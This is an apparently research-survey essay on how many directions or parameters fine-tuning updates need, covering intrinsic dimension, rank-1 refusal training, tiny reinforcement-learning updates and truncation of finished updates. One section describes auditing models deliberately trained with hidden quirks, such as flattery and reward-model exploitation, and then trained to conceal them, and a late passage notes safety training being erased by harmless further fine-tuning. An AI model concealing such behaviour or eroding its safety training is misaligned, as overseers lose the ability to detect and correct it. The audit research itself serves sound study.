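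The available measurements of refusal training do not show an unusually low rank. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found stable ranks of roughly 40 to 100 after full fine-tuning on refusals. These are well within the range of the supervised updates in *GRRR*, and mostly higher than those of the three mathematics models. The comparison is rough because the models and the amount of training differ.

A direct test would also need a control like Altaf's reversed preferences. Researchers could train one copy of a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, and train another on the same requests with refusals assigned at random. Both copies would learn to write refusals, but only the first would learn when to refuse. If their updates had the same rank, a low rank would reflect the wording of the refusals rather than the safety behavior.

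Guo and colleagues compared safety with a skill in the same model, but they measured the Fisher matrix, which describes how sensitive the model is to changes in its weights, rather than the training update itself. They estimated a rank of 8 for safety and 11 for the skill. For safety, the strongest direction accounted for about half of the total sensitivity. The lower rank for safety is consistent with the low-rank explanation, but the difference is small, and a model can be sensitive to changes along a few directions even if training moved its weights along many.

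## The smallest update that can teach a behavior

Full fine-tuning can use every direction of a weight matrix, so the rank of its update doesn't show how many directions the behavior needed. To find out, researchers limit the update's rank, as LoRA does, or the number of trainable parameters before training, then check whether the model still learns the behavior. A rank of 1 is enough to teach some models to refuse harmful requests. Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's mathematics with only 13 trainable parameters, so safety behaviors aren't the only ones that a small update can teach.

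### Intrinsic dimension

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, found a way to limit the number of trainable parameters without choosing which weights may change. They write all D weights of a network as one long list θ and train it in the form

θ = θ₀ + Pv,

where θ₀ contains the starting weights, P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns, and v is a list of d numbers that all start at zero. Training adjusts only v. With d = 1, the weights can only move back and forth along one random line, and each further dimension adds another random direction. The researchers repeat the training with larger and larger values of d. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which the network reaches 90 percent of the performance of an ordinary network with all its weights free. Li and colleagues also tried to require 100 percent, but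 then tiny differences in performance changed the answer a great deal.

They illustrate the idea with a model that has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100. The task requires only that the weights in the first group add up to 1, those in the second add up to 2, and so on. These ten conditions leave 990 directions in which the weights can change without affecting the result. The intrinsic dimension is 10 because changing the weights along ten random directions can almost certainly reach a solution, while nine are almost certainly too few.

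Real tasks can also need few dimensions. Li and colleagues found that a network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 to recognize handwritten digits. When they varied the network's size by a factor of 24, the number of dimensions needed changed by a factor of only 1.33. Balancing a simulated pendulum took 4 dimensions, and playing the video game Pong took about 6,000. But when they gave the 50,000 training digits random labels, which a network can only memorize, the number needed rose to 190,000.

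The requirement also depends on how well the network suits the task. A convolutional network, which is designed to use the relationships between neighboring pixels, needed only 290 dimensions for the digits. When the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way, it needed 1,400. A fully connected network needed 750 in both cases because it doesn't use the pixels' positions.

### What pretraining contributes

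A pretrained language model has learned much more before it starts a new task than a convolutional network has. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) measured how many dimensions such models need to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of parameters, needed 207, while the smaller and older BERT-Base needed 1,608.

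Across more than a dozen pretrained models, larger ones generally needed fewer dimensions. The models also differed in their pretraining, so size may not be the only reason. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining more directly by pretraining RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measuring the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension kept falling, although pretraining included none of the six tasks. Harder tasks needed more dimensions than easier ones throughout.

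The 90 percent criterion makes these tasks look easier than they are, because it counts accuracy that a model can reach with hardly any fine-tuning. On the same sentence task, *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (Zhang, Liu and Shao, 2023) reports 89.3 percent accuracy for a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base and 68.4 percent for one with its main layers frozen. Ninety percent of 89.3 is 80.4, so a model could meet the criterion with little more than half of the improvement from 68.4 to 89.3.

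The answer also depends on which directions are available. Zhang, Liu and Shao first fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base and recorded the path that its weights took. They then started again and let each main layer move only along the main directions of that path, usually 32. The average score on eight tasks was 84.4, compared with 85.4 for full fine-tuning and 71.1 for the same number of random directions. The first and last layers stayed fully trainable in each case. The choice of directions already contained information from a full training run on the same task, so 32 is not a fair count of what the model had to learn.

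### Solutions that training does not find

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, October 2026) defines intrinsic dimension precisely. For the set of all weight settings that solve a task, it is the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set with probability 1. If the set is flat, this equals its co-dimension, the total number of weights minus the dimension of the set. In the example with ten groups, that is 1,000 − 990 = 10.

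A curved set can have a higher intrinsic dimension than a flat set with the same number of dimensions. In three-dimensional space, a random line is certain to cross an infinite flat plane, so the plane has an intrinsic dimension of 1. The surface of a sphere is also two-dimensional, but a random line or plane can miss it, so its intrinsic dimension is 3. Any set of solutions that fits inside a finite region has the highest possible intrinsic dimension, however simple the task. For practical use, Araya and colleagues therefore suggest variants of the definition that require only a high probability of meeting the set, or only an approximate solution.

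They also warn that experiments with gradient-based training don't measure the intrinsic dimension itself. The result depends on the optimizer and on how good a solution has to be to count. Above a theoretical upper bound on the dimension, a random plane is certain to contain a perfect solution. In their tests on small synthetic networks with 30 or 50 inputs, training needed more dimensions than this bound, apparently because it did not find the solutions that existed.

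The same is true of a rank limit. If training succeeds with r = 1, then rank 1 is enough. If it fails, a different optimizer, learning rate or training signal might still find a rank-1 update that works.

### Few parameters and low rank

An update with few trainable parameters can have a very high rank. With one trainable parameter (d = 1) in the method of Li and colleagues, training only rescales a fixed random list of numbers, so the update to every weight matrix has full exact rank and a stable rank at the noise baseline.

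A rank-1 update can also have many trainable parameters. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) gives these counts for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Rank limit in each matrix | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA-XS | 1 | 196 |
| LoRA-XS | 32 | about 200,000 |
| LoRA | 1 | about 2.5 million |
| LoRA | 32 | about 81 million |

LoRA-XS, a LoRA variant, fixes the directions in advance. It takes the r strongest singular directions of the original weight matrix and trains only an r by r table for combining them. At r = 1, that is one number for each matrix. Ordinary LoRA also learns the input and output directions, which takes about 13,000 times as many parameters in this model. Both methods produce rank-1 updates, so the rank limit alone doesn't show how much freedom the training had.

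### Refusal at rank 1

The main evidence that a low-rank update is enough to teach safety comes from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Teaching them to refuse harmful requests tends to make them worse at reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that full fine-tuning does this by changing the weights in more directions than refusal requires. They tested this on three models, of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, that had learned to reason from the larger DeepSeek-R1. The training data paired harmful requests with the thought "I should not answer this question!" and a refusal.

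LoRA with r = 1, applied only to the feed-forward matrices, made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did. Their scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to their original levels, with small losses in some cases, such as the 14B model's programming, and small gains in others. Full fine-tuning lowered these scores. In the 14B model, none of the higher ranks tested gave a better balance between safety and mathematics than r = 1, and on science questions r = 1 was at or near the best.

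The 14B model did not need an update to every feed-forward matrix, even at r = 1. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman changed only one matrix in each of 16 middle layers, they got about the same balance on mathematics and science and a slightly worse one on programming. This smaller update had about 300,000 trainable parameters, in a model with 14 billion.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured a stable rank of 40 to 100 after full fine-tuning of the same model, and they describe this as quite high. It is well above 1, but a random matrix would have a stable rank of about 1,280 at the size of the model's 5,120 by 5,120 attention matrices, 490 at the size of its 1,024 by 5,120 attention matrices, and 1,980 at the size of its feed-forward matrices (5,120 by 13,824 or the reverse). The updates were therefore roughly 5 to 50 times more concentrated than random matrices, but they still used far more directions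 than refusal required.

The repetitive data may be why a low rank was enough. Every refusal in the training set starts with the same thought, so the model mostly has to learn when to produce one sentence. Labunets found that more varied refusals spread the change in a model's internal states over more directions. Varied refusals might also need a higher LoRA rank, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test this.

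It is also uncertain how much of the harm to reasoning came from high rank. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report that the fully fine-tuned models often refused ordinary programming problems unless the test's format forced them to start writing code. The training set contained only requests that the model should refuse, so nothing in it discouraged refusing harmless ones. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from models refusing problems they could still solve. Both methods also used the same learning rate, although the best rate depends on how many parameters are trainable. Full fine-tuning may have done more damage because it moved the weights further, regardless of the update's rank.

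The safety tests used plain harmful requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman left out jailbreaks because they think resisting them takes other defenses, such as input filters. Rank 1 was enough to teach these models refusal, but they didn't test whether the refusals survive further training, so their results don't show whether refusal learned this way is as durable as refusal learned with full fine-tuning.

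### A theory of excess rank

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also offer a mathematical explanation of why a low limit protects reasoning. They consider a single weight matrix that solves a base task perfectly and then has to learn a new one. The two tasks depend on perpendicular parts of the input. In the new task's data, the part that the base task uses contains only faint noise unrelated to the correct answers, so the best weights for that part are zero. Full fine-tuning eventually reaches those weights and erases the base task.

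LoRA can use only r directions. If the new task needs k of them and its signal is strong enough, training uses those k first. The excess directions, r − k of them, then go toward suppressing the noise, which training does by cancelling the strongest pieces of the base task's matrix. The resulting error on the base task is at most about

C · (r − k) / s,

where s is the stable rank of the base task's matrix and C is the error of a model that always outputs zero. The formula follows from the definition of stable rank, since no direction can hold more than 1/s of the matrix's energy. With ten excess directions, the base task's error is at most a tenth of C if s is 100, but it could be as large as C if s is 10.

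In numerical tests, the new task's matrix had a stable rank of 1.2. When the base task's matrix had the same stable rank, no value of r worked well for both tasks. A narrow range of values worked well for both when the base task's stable rank was 15.5, and a wide range did when it was 118.5. LoRA should therefore work best when the new task needs few directions and the old ability uses many.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman think refusal and reasoning fit this description, but they inferred reasoning's high rank from its complexity rather than measuring it. As a check, they used LoRA to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model without special reasoning training, to refuse harmful requests. LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and performance on other tasks. They suggest that following instructions is simpler than reasoning and so has a lower rank, which would make it easier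 to damage.

Model size is another possible explanation. The model is about five to nine times smaller than the reasoning models, and smaller models generally need more trainable parameters to learn a task. The theory also has trouble accounting for damage at r = 1, the researchers' default setting. At that rank, the update has no excess rank in any matrix that refusal needs to change, so the old ability should survive in those matrices whatever its stable rank.

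### Mathematics with 13 parameters

Early comparisons suggested that skills need more capacity than LoRA provides. In 2024, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* reported that LoRA learned less programming and mathematics than full fine-tuning but preserved more of the model's other abilities. In 2025, however, John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab reported in *LoRA Without Regret* that LoRA can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at rank 1.

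*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of trained parameters much further with a method called TinyLoRA. Like LoRA-XS, TinyLoRA works within the strongest singular directions of each weight matrix, usually the top two. It builds the table that combines these directions as a weighted sum of fixed random tables, and trains only the coefficients of that sum rather than the table itself. All the matrices in the model can share the same few coefficients.

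They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics problems. The table gives its average score on six mathematics tests.

| Trainable parameters | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87 percent. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got only 29 percent of its possible improvement from 16 parameters. Morris and colleagues found the same trend across the Qwen2.5 family, where larger models needed fewer trainable parameters in absolute terms to get close to their best performance.

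Their most quoted result is less impressive than it looks, because some of the gain may come from the model learning how to present an answer. Training 13 parameters raised the 7B model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76 to 91 percent. But in the experiments with harder training problems, the same model scored 88.2 percent on GSM8K before training and 91.8 percent after training 13 parameters. The untrained score evidently depends on the test's setup.

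Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions did much worse than reinforcement learning with so few parameters. With 13 parameters, it reached 83 percent on GSM8K, compared with 91 percent for reinforcement learning. With 120, the scores were 84 and 95 percent. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because supervised fine-tuning requires the model to absorb more information. In their reinforcement learning runs, the model wrote four answers to each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, and each answer was either right or wrong, so the rewards contained at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every word of each solution, including wording that is irrelevant to getting the answer right.

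Mathematics took 13 parameters with reinforcement learning, while the smallest successful refusal update took about 300,000 with supervised fine-tuning. These numbers don't show whether refusal is harder to teach, because the training methods differed and Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not try to minimize the number of parameters. A fair test would train both behaviors with the same method and find the fewest parameters that work for each, but nobody seems to have done this.

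Two updates can also produce matching scores while changing the model in different ways. Reece Shuttleworth and colleagues called the equivalence of LoRA and full fine-tuning "an illusion" in the title of a 2025 paper, which Morris and colleagues cite for the view that LoRA changes models only superficially. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that, in most of the 14B reasoning model's matrices, LoRA's refusal updates overlapped less with the original weights than those from full fine-tuning. The difference was sometimes small, and reducing the overlap further gave no consistent benefit.

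### Existing ability and new information

The distinction between using what a model already has and adding new information fits these results better than the distinction between safety and capability. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already knew how to solve the problems and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Refusal may be similar. Qi and colleagues showed that pretrained models can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training mainly has to teach the model when to begin one.

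If this is right, a model that knows less about a skill should need a larger update to learn it. Consistent with this, Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many trainable parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance in mathematics. This may be because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems, though the two model families also differ in design.

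The strongest evidence that some behaviors need a large update is the experiment with random labels. Learning to recognize digits took 750 dimensions because one rule covers all the images, while memorizing arbitrary labels took 190,000. Safety training could also resemble memorization if a developer wanted a model to refuse thousands of specific requests with no common feature, such as questions about a list of confidential projects. Each item on the list would be new information, so I wouldn't expect rank 1 to suffice.

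But new information doesn't always need a large update. Slocum and colleagues used LoRA to teach a model that cakes bake at 450 degrees. This claim was new to the model but contains very little information. So the amount of new information seems to matter more than whether there is any.

Most of the evidence for tiny updates comes from mathematics, but Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended it to programming, general knowledge and database queries. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning and LoRA at r = 64. They then trained a second copy, using TinyLoRA, to imitate the first, and rounded each trained parameter to one of five values. The second copy kept 84 to 97 percent of the first one's accuracy, although its update was on average about 15,000 times more compressible. This accuracy includes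 questions that the model could answer before any training. An update this small has little room for new facts, so the second copy's success on general knowledge probably comes from better use of what the model already knew.

On math tasks, training the tiny update to imitate the first copy gave about 10 percent higher rewards than training it directly with reinforcement learning. The tiny update could hold a better solution than direct reinforcement learning produced, so the smallest update that works depends on the training method as well as the behavior.

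This makes it hard to infer that a behavior is fragile because a small update can teach it. If refusal is fragile because a rank-1 update is enough to teach it, then mathematical skill learned with 13 parameters should be at least as fragile. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning both models on the same unrelated data, but Morris and colleagues did not.

### Counting bits

Bits are a more direct measure of how much a model had to learn. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret the intrinsic dimension as the length of a task's description for someone who already has the pretrained model. That person needs only the d trained numbers and the seed that generated the random directions to reconstruct the fine-tuned model. For RoBERTa-Large and the sentence task, the numbers and seed take up less than a kilobyte.

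Such a count gives only an upper limit, which can be far too high. A random label for one of ten digits contains about 3.3 bits, so 50,000 labels contain about 166,000 bits. The network that memorized them used 190,000 numbers, or about 6.1 million bits at 32 bits each. That is 37 times what the labels contain, even though the network only had to get 90 percent of them right.

Counts from different papers can also differ in what they include and which model they start from. The 13 parameters of Morris and colleagues take up 208 bits, but that excludes the code that turns them into an update, and the original model could already solve most school mathematics problems. The shortest successful program of Vergara-Browne and colleagues took 4,358 bits in total, and it started from a pretrained model that solved less than a third of these problems.

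Unlike rank, a count of bits can guarantee something about a model's behavior. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower limit on how well a trained model will do on new problems of the same kind. Leaving out some smaller terms, the limit is the model's accuracy on the training problems minus

√(C ln 2 / 2m),

where C is the size of the update in bits and m is the number of training problems. An update of 4,000 bits cannot store the answers to 456,285 problems, the number in their mathematics set, so most of its success has to come from something more general. The formula subtracts only about 5.5 percentage points in that case. For an update of a million bits it subtracts 87 points, which leaves almost no guarantee.

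The rank of the update can't replace C in this formula, because updates of the same rank can require very different numbers of bits. At 16 bits per parameter, a rank-1 update to Qwen2.5-7B takes about 3,100 bits with LoRA-XS and 40 million with LoRA. A small C also doesn't mean that training changed only a small part of the model, since TinyLoRA's 13 numbers can alter every attention and feed-forward matrix.

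## How much of a finished update carries the behavior

Researchers use truncation to find out how much of an update a behavior depends on. They decompose the update to each weight matrix into rank-1 pieces, keep the k strongest, and add them to the original weights:

W + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ.

They then test the resulting model at different values of k to find the rank sufficient to retain the behavior.

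Truncating a finished update is different from training under a rank limit. A LoRA run with r = 1 is limited to one direction per matrix from the start, so training can optimize that direction for the behavior. Truncation to k = 1 keeps the strongest direction from an unrestricted run, which may not be the one that matters most to the behavior. If the truncated update still produces the behavior, then a suitable rank-1 update exists, though training with r = 1 might not find it. Some other rank-1 update might still work even if the truncated one fails.

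Dropping the weak directions of a finished update can also produce a different model from training with low-rank LoRA. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) studied models that had learned shortcuts, which are features that often accompany the right answer in the training data but aren't the reason for it. Dropping the weak directions preserved the models' accuracy and made them rely less on the shortcuts. On a dataset of online comments, low-rank LoRA training also reduced this reliance, but only because the models learned the task less well.

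### Mathematics in one direction

Truncation has been most successful with reinforcement learning in mathematics. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and kept only the top direction of each matrix's update. On average, the truncated models reached 99.17 percent of the fully trained models' accuracy.

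Expressing a model's accuracy as a share of the fully trained model's accuracy overstates how much of the gain survived, because it includes problems the model could solve before training. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base on a mathematics test from 73.9 to 88.5 percent. The untrained model therefore already had 84 percent of the trained model's accuracy. A model that reached 99 percent of the trained model's accuracy would still have kept about 94 percent of the gain.

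A result from poker avoids this problem because the model could barely play at first. Cai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Kuhn poker, a very simple version of the game. Its win rate against another language model rose from 3 percent early in training to 65 percent at the end. With only the top direction of each update, it won 62 percent of the time.

Cai and colleagues also amplified the direction they kept until it was as large as the whole update had been, so this was not pure truncation. In a model trained with DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, the top direction had 19.3 percent of the update's norm (the square root of its energy), or less than 4 percent of its energy, so they made it about five times as strong as training had. When they varied the strength, accuracy rose rapidly and peaked at about 70 percent of the full norm. One direction per matrix is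 enough for the skill when amplified, but it would probably recover much less of the gain at its original strength.

When Cai and colleagues tested other strong directions individually, several also improved reasoning, though by less than the top direction. Removing the top direction might therefore leave much of the skill intact, as in the toy model with ten redundant signals.

The mathematical gains were also concentrated at the start of the answer. Cai and colleagues had the original model continue from the first 20 tokens of the reduced model's answers, about one sentence, and its accuracy approached that of the fully trained model. Refusal likewise depends heavily on an answer's opening words. A skill can evidently be as concentrated as a safety behavior, both in the weights and in the answer. Mathematics needed a rank no higher here than the 3 to 6 that Perin and colleagues report for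 retaining safety, although the two groups used different tests.

### The training method matters

Cai and colleagues repeated the test on models that had learned mathematics in other ways. The table gives each truncated model's accuracy as a percentage of the fully trained model's.

| Directions kept | Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | Preference training (DPO) | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
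| One | 100 | 62 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 75 | 4 |
| 50% | 100 | 88 | 12 |
| 90% | 100 | 93 | 47 |

The behavior was mathematics in every case, so the large differences must come from the training method and data. The training method can therefore confound a truncation test that compares safety with skill, just as it can confound a comparison of measured ranks.

At 2.5 percent of the full accuracy, the model with the supervised fine-tuning update solves almost nothing, which is far worse than the original model. The supervised update was about a thousand times as large as the one from reinforcement learning, and putting all of that into a single direction probably broke the model. This doesn't explain the last row, because keeping 90 percent of the directions should require almost no amplification to make up for the missing ones. The model still lost more than half of its accuracy, which suggests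 that even the weakest directions of the supervised update mattered.

### What happens to other abilities

Truncation that preserves a model's mathematical ability can still change its performance on other tasks. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) applied the same amplified truncation to five reasoning models and tested them on other tasks. The four models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone dropped by 3.8 to 4.5 percentage points on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, and also scored lower on tests of general knowledge. The fifth model, whose training had included supervised fine-tuning, improved from 45 to 66 percent on SafetyBench.

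Ye and colleagues' truncated model more likely became less safe because one direction was amplified than because the weaker directions were removed. The original update, which was spread over many directions, did not do the same damage. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the starting point for one of the models, scored 78.3 percent on SafetyBench. The score was almost unchanged after reinforcement learning, at 77.4, but the truncated version scored 73.2. Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions maintain safety and knowledge, but training had not improved safety, so those directions contained no safety gain to lose.

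### A straight path is not a low-rank update

Wei and colleagues also report that the gains from reinforcement learning are "rank-1", but their rank describes the path the weights took during training. They saved a model after every training step and listed all the changes to a weight matrix as one long row of numbers. They then stacked the rows from successive steps and decomposed the resulting table. If the table has rank 1, the weights moved along a straight line, but the change to the matrix itself can still have full rank.

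The path was straight enough that Wei and colleagues could use the first 15 percent of the steps to extrapolate a version of Qwen3-4B-Base that scored 85.6 percent on the mathematics test, compared with 85.5 percent after full training. This saves computation, but it doesn't show how many directions of each matrix the skill needs.

An update can be simple in this sense and still lose the behavior when truncated. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) found this in models that had learned to carry out algorithms. Keeping the top 50 directions of each matrix preserved about 88 percent of the update's energy, but the models did no better than chance, and their performance began to recover only at around 80 to 100 directions. The share of energy preserved is therefore a poor guide to how much of the behavior survives.

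### The head and tail of preference updates

In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested both the strong and the weak directions of an update. They trained models with DPO and rank-64 LoRA, then split each update into a head of the 16 strongest directions and a tail of the other 48. The Direct run favored tasks that need little reasoning, and the Deliberate run favored tasks with several steps. The table gives the percentage of tasks each version solved.

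| Part of the update added | Direct, familiar tasks | Direct, unfamiliar tasks | Deliberate, familiar tasks | Deliberate, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 8.6 | 16.1 | 8.6 |
| Head and tail | 22.6 | 6.3 | 21.0 | 1.3 |
| Head only | 0.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 17.5 |
| Tail only | 15.7 | 8.9 | 15.9 | 8.3 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the head as dominant because it changed the model's behavior a great deal by itself, while the tail by itself had almost no effect. But the head alone did not reproduce what the model had learned in training. In the Direct run, the model solved 22.6 percent of familiar tasks with the full update and almost none with only the head.

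The tail must therefore matter when the head is present, even though it does nothing alone, so testing part of an update in isolation can miss most of what that part contributes. The tail also seems to be specific to its own head. When Zhang and colleagues combined the head from one run with the tail from the other, the borrowed tail did not restore the missing performance. The model's scores differed from the head-only version's by about 3 percentage points on average.

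### Enough at the end but not during training

Zhang and colleagues then restricted the update during training by keeping only its 16 strongest directions after every step. With ordinary training, accuracy on familiar tasks rose from 13.9 percent to 27.8 percent in the Direct run and 32.5 percent in the Deliberate run. With the restriction, it reached only 16.3 and 19.8 percent. On unfamiliar tasks, the restricted models solved 1.0 and 2.3 percent, fewer than the 6.8 percent the original model solved.

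A set of directions can be enough to produce a behavior in a finished model but not enough to learn it. Truncating a finished update relies on the full training run having established which directions are strong, and nobody knows this early in training. Each step also depends on the weights that earlier steps produced, so a direction that is weak at the end may have helped determine which others became strong. Restricting the update after every step removes that influence and can delete a useful direction before it has had time to grow.

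Part of the shortfall may come from rewriting the update after every step, which could disrupt the averages over past steps that most optimizers rely on. An ordinary LoRA run with r = 16 would be a useful control.

Zhang and colleagues also deleted the 16 strongest directions after every step. The resulting models had exactly the same average scores as the original. The procedure removes any direction that starts to become strong, so this result doesn't rule out that a model can learn from weak directions.

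Restricting an update during training doesn't always do so much harm. Ye and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on arithmetic puzzles, replacing the accumulated update with its top direction every ten steps. The model scored lower than an unrestricted model on the training problems, but only marginally lower on new problems. Ten steps may have been long enough for new directions to develop. The puzzles may also have required less learning than Zhang and colleagues' tasks, since the model may already have had most of the ability it needed.

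### Exposing a hidden quirk

Truncation can also separate behaviors that a model learned at different times. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to test methods for finding hidden behavior. Each model has one of 14 quirks, such as flattering the user or opposing AI regulation. Half of the models learned their quirk from 40,000 invented documents describing it, and the other half from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit to their quirks.

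In a later test in 2026, researchers kept only the top direction of each model's update in every matrix, then asked the model 15 general questions meant to elicit a confession. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the quirk. At least one guess was right for 85 to 98 percent of the document-trained models, but for only 18 to 38 percent of the models trained on conversations.

Truncation does well on document-trained models, but Sheshadri and colleagues had already reached 83 to 87 percent on these models by having a helper model write many text openings for the audited model to continue. They used a smaller investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, so some of the improvement over their result may come from using GPT-5 as the investigator. Truncation also requires the original weights, which an outside auditor may not have.

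The researchers who ran the truncation test suggest that the top direction carries the quirk, while weaker directions carry the later training not to reveal it. They call this idea speculative because there is no strong reason for training to separate the two behaviors so neatly. In one document-trained model, most of the matrices they examined had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so their updates were unusually concentrated.

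The way AuditBench built its models makes the idea more plausible. Sheshadri and colleagues taught the quirk with one LoRA update, froze it, trained a second LoRA update to suppress confessions, and added the two together. Suppose that in some matrix the quirk has a strength of 10 along one direction, the suppression has a strength of 4 along another, and the two directions have perpendicular inputs and perpendicular outputs. Keeping only the top direction of the sum would then preserve the quirk exactly and remove the suppression completely. If the two updates overlapped, the top direction would contain some of each. Anyone with both updates could test the idea by checking which of them the top direction resembles.

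The difference between the two groups has another possible explanation. Before the training against confession, models trained on documents confessed in 59 percent of their answers, compared with 10.5 percent for models trained on conversations. The documents had described the quirk in words, while the conversations had only shown it. Even if truncation removed all the suppression, it would only return the models to their earlier state, so those trained on conversations would still rarely confess.

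Low confession rates may not fully explain the success rate of 18 to 38 percent. If each answer were independent, a model that confesses in 10.5 percent of its answers would confess at least once in 15 answers about 81 percent of the time, which is much higher. But the 10.5 percent is an average, and it could come from a few models that confessed often and many that never did. The updates of models trained on conversations also had higher stable ranks, so truncation may have separated the quirk from the suppression less cleanly.

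A simpler possibility is that weakening the update in any way would disrupt the suppression. Shrinking the whole update without removing any directions would test this. Altaf found that shrinking an update improved a model's performance at mathematics more than editing the update by rank did, so this control could well make a difference.

The researchers also truncated the update of a model trained to exploit 52 supposed biases in the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. With one direction kept per matrix, the investigator identified none of the biases in its ten guesses. With two or three directions, it identified three. The update had a higher stable rank than those in AuditBench, which fits the idea that more behaviors need more directions, but this was a brief experiment on a single model.

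### Keeping every direction roughly

Work on compression suggests that a behavior can depend on many of an update's directions. Companies that serve many fine-tuned versions of one model can save memory by storing the original weights once and a compressed update for each version. In 2024, two research groups found that truncating the update to its largest directions worked less well than storing many more directions imprecisely.

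*BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) stores one bit per weight, recording whether the weight went up or down, plus one number per matrix for the typical size of a change. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the error in the compressed update has about 36 percent of the real update's energy, but it is spread across the whole matrix, and the method doesn't deliberately remove any direction. The table compares this method with truncation for Llama-2-7B-Chat. MT-Bench grades conversations from 1 to 10.

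| Version of the update | GSM8K (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 13.6 | not tested |
| Full update | 22.7 | 6.56 |
| One bit per weight | 18.3 | 6.31 |
| Top 128 directions | 17.8 | 5.68 |
| Top 16 directions | 7.1 | 4.73 |

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, storing 128 directions of the update takes as much memory as storing one bit per weight. The two versions did about equally well in mathematics, but the one-bit version was much better at conversation. A version with only 16 directions scored lower in mathematics than the model with no update. After Liu and colleagues calibrated the compressed versions to imitate the full model, the gap in mathematics widened. The one-bit version reached 20.2 percent on GSM8K, while the 128-direction version fell to 11.8 percent.

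*Delta-CoMe* (Ping, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the tradeoff between precision and the number of directions more directly. It compressed the update of a mathematics model to a sixteenth of its size in several ways. At that size, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has room for 128 directions at 16 bits per number, or about 683 at 3 bits. The model scored 43.3 percent on GSM8K with the 16-bit version and 51.8 percent with the 3-bit version. The best version scored 53.6 percent, using 8 bits for the top two directions, 3 bits for the next 32, and 2 bits for the rest.

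Ping and colleagues' method averaged 53.2 across eight tests that included programming, conversation and images, compared with 53.5 for the uncompressed models and 47.8 for truncation. It makes sense to store the strongest directions more precisely, but the weaker ones clearly contribute to these models' abilities.

The number of directions a model needs also depends on the difficulty of the test. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) found that keeping 5 percent of the directions was enough to match the average accuracy of fine-tuned models on 20 smaller tasks. But on its main benchmarks, dropping even the weakest 5 percent reduced accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. If a safety test contains only plain harmful requests, a truncated model might pass it and still fail on requests unlike those in its training data.

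## Whether rank predicts how well a behavior resists attack and how far it spreads

Researchers could test directly whether low rank makes safety fragile by training copies of one model to refuse harmful requests, using the same data but different rank limits. They would choose checkpoints with equal refusal rates, give each the same further training, and see whether the higher-rank copies kept refusing longer. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find. The closest ones vary something else, such as the amount of safety data or the rank of the further training.

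*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a model without refusal that was taught safe behavior with LoRA, with the update then merged into the weights. The safety disappeared after further LoRA training on 400 conversations, even when none of them were harmful. The researchers suggest, without testing it, that the new training overrode the small safety update. But "small" could refer to the update's rank or its size, and they had no high-rank safety update for comparison, so the result doesn't show whether higher rank would have helped. High rank doesn't guarantee that safety lasts, since harmless data also removed much of the safety in Perin and colleagues' models, whose safety updates used more than 2,000 directions in a typical matrix.

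### More safety data

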